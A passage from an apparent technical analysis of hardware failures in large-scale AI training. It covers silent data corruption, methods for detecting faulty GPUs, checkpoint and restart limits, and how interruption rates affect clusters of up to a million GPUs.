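These injected faults were harsher than most real ones. In models with about 130 million weights, Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1% of steps, flipping four random bits in each value. Altenbernd and colleagues chose one bit at a time to flip.

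In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated part of an Nvidia data-center GPU down to its logic gates. To imitate a broken GPU, they held one signal at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took three million hours. About half of the 600 million corrupted values became zero. Only 1% became infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Most of the rest had several wrong bits, more often in the fraction than in the exponent.

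A typical wrong number is therefore probably less harmful than a flipped high exponent bit. But a fault in a GPU's control circuits could also replace 20% to 75% of a processing unit's output with zeros, an effect that single-bit experiments do not reproduce. The zeros may partly reflect the test setup, since the output memory was initially filled with zeros and a skipped calculation left them in place.

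The effect of model size is also uncertain. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study on real faulty hardware, reports NaNs when training larger models and finds that the damage depends strongly on training stability. Large models may therefore be more fragile than the small ones used in most experiments. But a large job also combines one faulty GPU's gradients with those of many healthy replicas, which dilutes all but the largest errors.

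### Finding the faulty chip

Operators test GPUs before a job, but the manufacturer's full tests take hours and miss many defects. Zheng and colleagues report that standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight machines known to corrupt data, and the tests detected only two. Those eight were hard cases, since they had all passed such tests before. One faulty GPU passed every test after a reboot and corrupted data again a month later.

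Monitoring the loss and the size of the gradients adds almost no overhead, but small errors are hard to see this way. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the loss moved by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Checking for NaNs and infinities adds equally little overhead. It catches more than the 1% in the simulation would suggest, because one NaN among thousands of wrong values is enough to raise an alarm, but it would have missed most of ByteDance's incidents.

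Comparing two runs of the same calculation is more sensitive, but the runs have to be deterministic, meaning healthy GPUs give exactly the same result each time. Normally they do not, because the order of additions can vary between runs, and rounding after each addition can then change the last digits.

Meta built a deterministic training program that fits on a single server. Meta runs it on many servers with the same data and suspects any server whose checkpoint differs from the others. The servers cannot do other work during the test. Meta also had to switch off the optimizations in FlashAttention, a fast attention program. Three of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues tested failed in FlashAttention, so Meta's test might miss faults of that kind.

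ByteDance made the real training job deterministic instead, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. When something looks wrong, the system returns to the latest checkpoint, gives the same data to two groups of GPUs and compares their outputs. The search slows the job by 3%. Zheng and colleagues report that training resumes within an hour, without the suspect group, and that the system has dealt with 40 incidents. But the search starts only after a person or an automated check detects a problem, and a rare error may not recur during the rerun.

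Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) technical report describes a system that immediately repeats any suspicious step and compares checksums (short summaries of intermediate results) from each chip. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is about one detected case per 6,700 steps. If a step took 20 seconds, as in Meta's large test, there would be one case every day and a half, far more than the 2023 estimate. Google does not give its step length, and one bad chip may account for several cases.

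The method now finds chips with intermittent faults within a few minutes instead of many hours. It cannot find an error that leaves the measurements looking normal. A chip that makes the same mistake every time could also go undetected unless another chip repeats its work.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a similar method that repeats a step when the size of the weight updates changes abruptly. Injected faults raised the final loss of their largest model from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. Without the repeats, each fault in their tests set training back 30 to 40 steps. The checks slowed training by at most 1%, but Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 11% to 12% for the same method on other models. Altenbernd and colleagues also switched off the faults during the repeats, whereas a real defect could corrupt the repeated step too.

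The remaining option is to check the calculations themselves. Doing everything twice would double the computation, so AEGIS uses comparisons that need less. To check a matrix product A × B, it adds up each row of the result and compares the sums with A multiplied by the row sums of B. The two should agree, and calculating the second takes far less work than repeating the full product.

Ma and colleagues had found such checksums unreliable on their faulty servers. One difficulty is that rounding in 16-bit numbers hides small errors. AEGIS therefore takes its sums from 32-bit intermediate results, which in tests revealed errors about 10,000 times smaller.

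AEGIS also compares results that training calculates twice anyway. To save memory, GPUs discard some results of the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. The two versions should match exactly. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums found the other six. AEGIS slowed production training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications. It missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model without checks. Lei and colleagues reran whole jobs and found no other missed GPUs, but say they cannot rule them out.

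Xia and colleagues designed their TrainSDC system around the errors that do lasting damage. It calculates queries and keys twice, and elsewhere in the forward pass it checks for a GPU whose values grow or shrink differently from those on the other GPUs. In the backward pass, it multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ and divides them again before the update. A gradient of 0.01 becomes about 328, whose first exponent bit is already 1, so flipping that bit makes the number tiny instead of enormous. The scaling does not protect gradients smaller than about 0.00006 from that flip.

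TrainSDC slowed training by 1.7% on a model with a billion weights and by 6.8% on one with 600 million. Under the heaviest injected faults, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected models performed almost as well as models trained without faults. But Xia and colleagues assumed that a fault would not affect a calculation and its repeat in the same way. All the production incidents AEGIS found came from lasting defects, and some of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined gave wrong results every time. If such a GPU makes the same error twice, the two results match and the check passes.

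## What failure rates imply for the size of future runs

Patel and Nishball warned in June 2024 that a job on 100,000 GPUs could spend more time restarting than training, but Epoch AI calculated that checkpointing could handle the failures in runs on tens of millions of GPUs. The two analyses differ mainly in which losses they count from each failure.

### The 26-minute forecast

Patel and Nishball assumed that each GPU has one link to its nearest switch and that a link lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, the first failure would then come after about 26 minutes. Some operators use paired links, which need half as many transceivers. Patel and Nishball assumed an average life of four years for those, so the first failure would come after about 42 minutes. *MCCL*, an October 2026 paper on communication software, still repeated the half-hour estimate.

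Published records suggest that links last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches failed each month. At that rate, a link would last 146 years on average, and 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

Meta's counts of interruptions also suggest that five years underestimates a link's life by a factor of ten or more, although links in a brand-new cluster may well fail more often. Switches and cables stopped the Llama 3 job once per 607,000 GPU-hours and the 32,000-GPU job once per 1.6 million. With one link per GPU, a link would last at least 69 years at the Llama 3 job's rate and 179 at the 32,000-GPU job's. If every communication timeout in the 32,000-GPU job was also a network fault, the 179 years would fall to 67.

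The warning about restarts was more accurate. By Meta's calculation, full restarts at 100,000 GPUs would take ten minutes out of every 18, though most of the faults causing them would be outside the network. Patel and Nishball proposed copying the model's state from other GPUs' memory, but this would have helped less than they thought. In Meta's measurements, reconnecting the GPUs and running the slow first step together took more than six minutes, which faster copying would not reduce.

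### Epoch AI's limit

Epoch AI calculated the cluster size at which saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. It assumed one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Saving that model to storage takes about 2.5 seconds, and a cluster of about 70 million GPUs would fail every 2.5 seconds on average. Copying the state to other GPUs' memory takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to 560 million GPUs.

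A company with that many GPUs would train a larger model, with larger checkpoints. Epoch AI estimated the model's size with the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with P weights needs about 6 × P × 20P = 120P² operations. If total network bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, Epoch AI then gets a limit of nine sextillion GPUs (9 × 10²¹). If bandwidth grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, the limit is 94 billion.

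Both results are too high because Epoch AI set 120P² equal to the operations the cluster performs in one second instead of in a whole run. For 16,384 GPUs, its formula gives a model with 256 million weights, whereas Llama 3 had 405 billion. Including the 4.7 million seconds in a 54-day run gives about 550 billion, which is much closer. The two limits then fall to about two quadrillion GPUs and 43 million GPUs.

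The lower limit assumes a very poor network, in which 100,000 GPUs share the bandwidth of 316. Meta's real network for 100,000 GPUs reduces bandwidth between its sections by a factor of only 2.8. So even after the correction, saving checkpoints should not constrain any announced cluster.

### Adding the restart time

Restart time limits the size of a run much more than the time needed to save a checkpoint. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a run on 300,000 GPUs would fail every ten minutes on average, which is as long as Meta's restart takes. The corresponding limit from saving alone is 70 million GPUs.

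Adding GPUs stops paying off at the same point. Suppose failures strike at random, a job on N GPUs has one every K/N hours, and each failure forces a restart of R hours. If another failure strikes during the restart, the restart begins again. The job is then training only when no failure has occurred in the last R hours, which is true for a share e^(−RN/K) of the time. The useful output, measured in GPUs that never stop, is

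N × e^(−RN/K)

This peaks at N = K/R, where the job trains 37% of the time. With K = 50,000 GPU-hours and R = ten minutes, 100,000 GPUs do the work of 72,000 that never stop, 200,000 do the work of 103,000, and 300,000 do the work of 110,000. Beyond 300,000, every added GPU slows the run. The real peak would be at a smaller N, because reconnecting takes longer in larger clusters.

The same formula gives a higher effective training time at 100,000 GPUs than Meta's figure of 44%. Meta treated failures as evenly spaced, so that each one stops training for the full ten minutes. Random failures sometimes happen during a restart, and the two delays overlap. With a failure every 18 minutes on average, the job would train 57% of the time, or about half the time if we exclude repeating work lost since the last checkpoint.

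Epoch AI left restarts out of the formula for its limits, but it expected ready spares and copies in GPU memory to make recovery fast, and said that significant engineering work remained. Meta's FT-HSDP, which restarts only the failed replica, is an example of such work. With a three-minute stall per failure, the peak moves from 300,000 GPUs to one million.

Spares have taken up more of the cluster than the 1% or less that Epoch AI expected, at Meta and elsewhere. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes training on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight are spares that run lower-priority work until the main job needs them.

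Epoch AI's failure rate also excludes events that hit many machines at once, such as fires, earthquakes and power cuts. Its analysis relies on occasional saves to remote storage to recover from those. Meta's layout offers some further protection because each replica sits within one building. If the 12 replicas in Meta's largest test were spread evenly over its four buildings, losing one building would stop three replicas and leave nine running.

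Silent data corruption is harder to include in the calculation because the damage depends on how long it goes unnoticed. At the rates Meta and ByteDance have reported, a job on a million GPUs would have a detected case every 1.5 to 3.5 hours. The number of faulty machines would grow more slowly than the number of cases, but engineers still could not keep up by hand. The run would need automatic checks to find and remove faulty machines before they corrupt many checkpoints.

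### Do failures grow only in proportion to GPUs?

All these projections assume that GPU-hours per interruption stay constant as clusters grow. The published figures vary more than sixfold, but show no consistent trend with cluster size.

| Job or estimate | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at one million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, an earlier Meta language model | 992 | 13,600 | 49 seconds |
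| Meta's 2024 projection from older clusters | 16,384 | 29,500 | 1.8 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B, unexpected interruptions | 16,384 | 50,700 | 3.0 minutes |
| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 5.0 minutes |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 minutes |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | part or all of a cluster of hundreds of thousands | 47,000 | 2.8 minutes |
| Prometheus after further fixes | same cluster | 54,000 | 3.2 minutes |

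The smallest job, OPT-175B, had the worst failure rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that it needed more than 105 restarts in 60 days on 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Experience with a given type of hardware seems to affect the failure rate more than the number of GPUs does.

The 2024 projection came from Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, which drew on 11 months of records from two research clusters, covering over 150 million A100 GPU-hours. It predicted a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs, whereas the Llama 3 job ran for 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions. One commentary describes the study's model as "a pile of nodes connected in series", meaning that the whole job fails whenever any one node does. Proportional scaling relies on this assumption.

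Newer chips alone probably do not explain why Llama 3 did better, because *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the A100. The Llama 3 cluster was also dedicated to one large job, while Meta's research clusters ran millions of small jobs for many users.

The estimate for 100,000 GPUs is the only sign that large clusters fail disproportionately often, and Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why it is so much worse than the rate for their 32,000-GPU job. If the 2024 projection is scaled up in proportion to size, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 17.7 minutes, which rounds to their estimate of 18. The match may be a coincidence, but if their estimate does come from the older A100 clusters, it is not evidence that failures rise faster than cluster size.

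Hardware age could matter too. Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period, because of manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes. The early trouble on Prometheus fits this pattern. Such bursts do more harm than a constant failure rate with the same average. *SPARe* simulated clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs in which failures came faster at first. When few groups of GPUs shared the same work, the whole job had to restart much more often than predicted for a constant rate.

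### A run on a million GPUs

Lee and colleagues expect Prometheus to grow to roughly a million GPUs working "in lockstep". At the latest rate of 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a job using all of them would be interrupted every 3.2 minutes. If Meta reaches its target of 100,000 GPU-hours, the interval would be six minutes. A full ten-minute restart would be impractical in either case, because the next failure would usually occur before it finished.

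The table below applies the formula for random failures to a job that restarts only the failed replica. It uses stalls of three minutes, the total that Salpekar and colleagues assume, and 1.5 minutes, which they expect the first part of the stall alone to take after fixes.

| GPU-hours per interruption | Interval | Time spent training, 3-minute stall | Time spent training, 1.5-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|
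| 54,000 (latest) | 3.2 minutes | 40% | 63% |
| 100,000 (target) | 6 minutes | 61% | 78% |

The three-minute column is more realistic for now, because the 1.5-minute figure leaves out the second stall, when the repaired replica rejoins. At the latest failure rate and a three-minute stall, half a million GPUs would do the work of 315,000 that never stop, and a million would do the work of about 400,000, so doubling the cluster would speed up training by only about a quarter.

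Meta could shorten the stall, because its tracing tool could identify most failed machines well before the 60-second timeout expires. Salpekar and colleagues plan to connect the two systems.

The table doesn't count the work lost while failed replicas are being repaired. If one fails every 3.2 minutes and each takes ten minutes to repair, about three are missing at any time, which would be a quarter of the cluster if it had 12 replicas. If each replica instead had 8,192 GPUs, the size in Meta's test, a million GPUs would form 122 replicas, and three would be 2.5% of the cluster. But Meta designed its new all-reduce for up to 16 replicas, and a larger model might not fit into 8,192 GPUs.

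The number of physical GPUs may also turn out smaller than a million. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (October 2026) estimates that the cluster's current computing power equals that of 536,000 H100s, and projects 1,164,000 for the third quarter of 2028. It also estimates that the cluster uses Nvidia's B300 chips, each of which does the work of more than two H100s. The cluster would then have fewer than 600,000 chips in 2028, and interruptions would be at least five and a half minutes apart at the latest rate. More powerful chips allow larger runs without proportionally more failures, as long as each chip is about as reliable as the one before.

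Meta already plans for large losses on a much smaller cluster. In the 73,728-GPU cluster that Quirk and colleagues modelled, 31.5% of GPU time is lost. Idle spares account for about 12 percentage points, and interruptions account for most of the other 19 or so, since saving checkpoints takes almost no time.

### From lost time to delay

At 44% effective training time, a run that needs 90 days of uninterrupted training takes 205 days. At 85%, it takes 106. A company could instead keep the run at 90 days and wait until it has enough extra computing power to make up for the loss. If the computing power used for the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, and the effective training time is E, the wait in months is

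12 × ln(1/E) / ln(g)

The table assumes fourfold growth and shows how the result changes with slower or faster growth.

| Effective training time | Threefold growth a year | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 85% | 1.8 months | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 44% | 9.0 months | 7.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 40% | 10.0 months | 7.9 months | 6.8 months |

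Prometheus reached more than 85% in pretraining, so interruptions and slowdowns set it back by at most about a month and a half. This delay does not accumulate from year to year if the percentage stays the same. It grows only if clusters expand faster than engineers can reduce failures and stalls, as in the 40% case for a million GPUs.

Changes in training methods may ease the problem. Prometheus achieved more than 90% in reinforcement learning, possibly because much of that work is generating answers, which separate groups of GPUs can do without waiting for one another at every step. Epoch AI also considers a shift towards training methods in which GPUs communicate mostly with others nearby. If groups of GPUs trained independently for many steps and combined their results only occasionally, a failure would stall one group, and the others would have to wait only if that group was still down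 when the results were next combined. Such a run could grow well past the peak calculated above, provided the model learned as well as it does in synchronous training.
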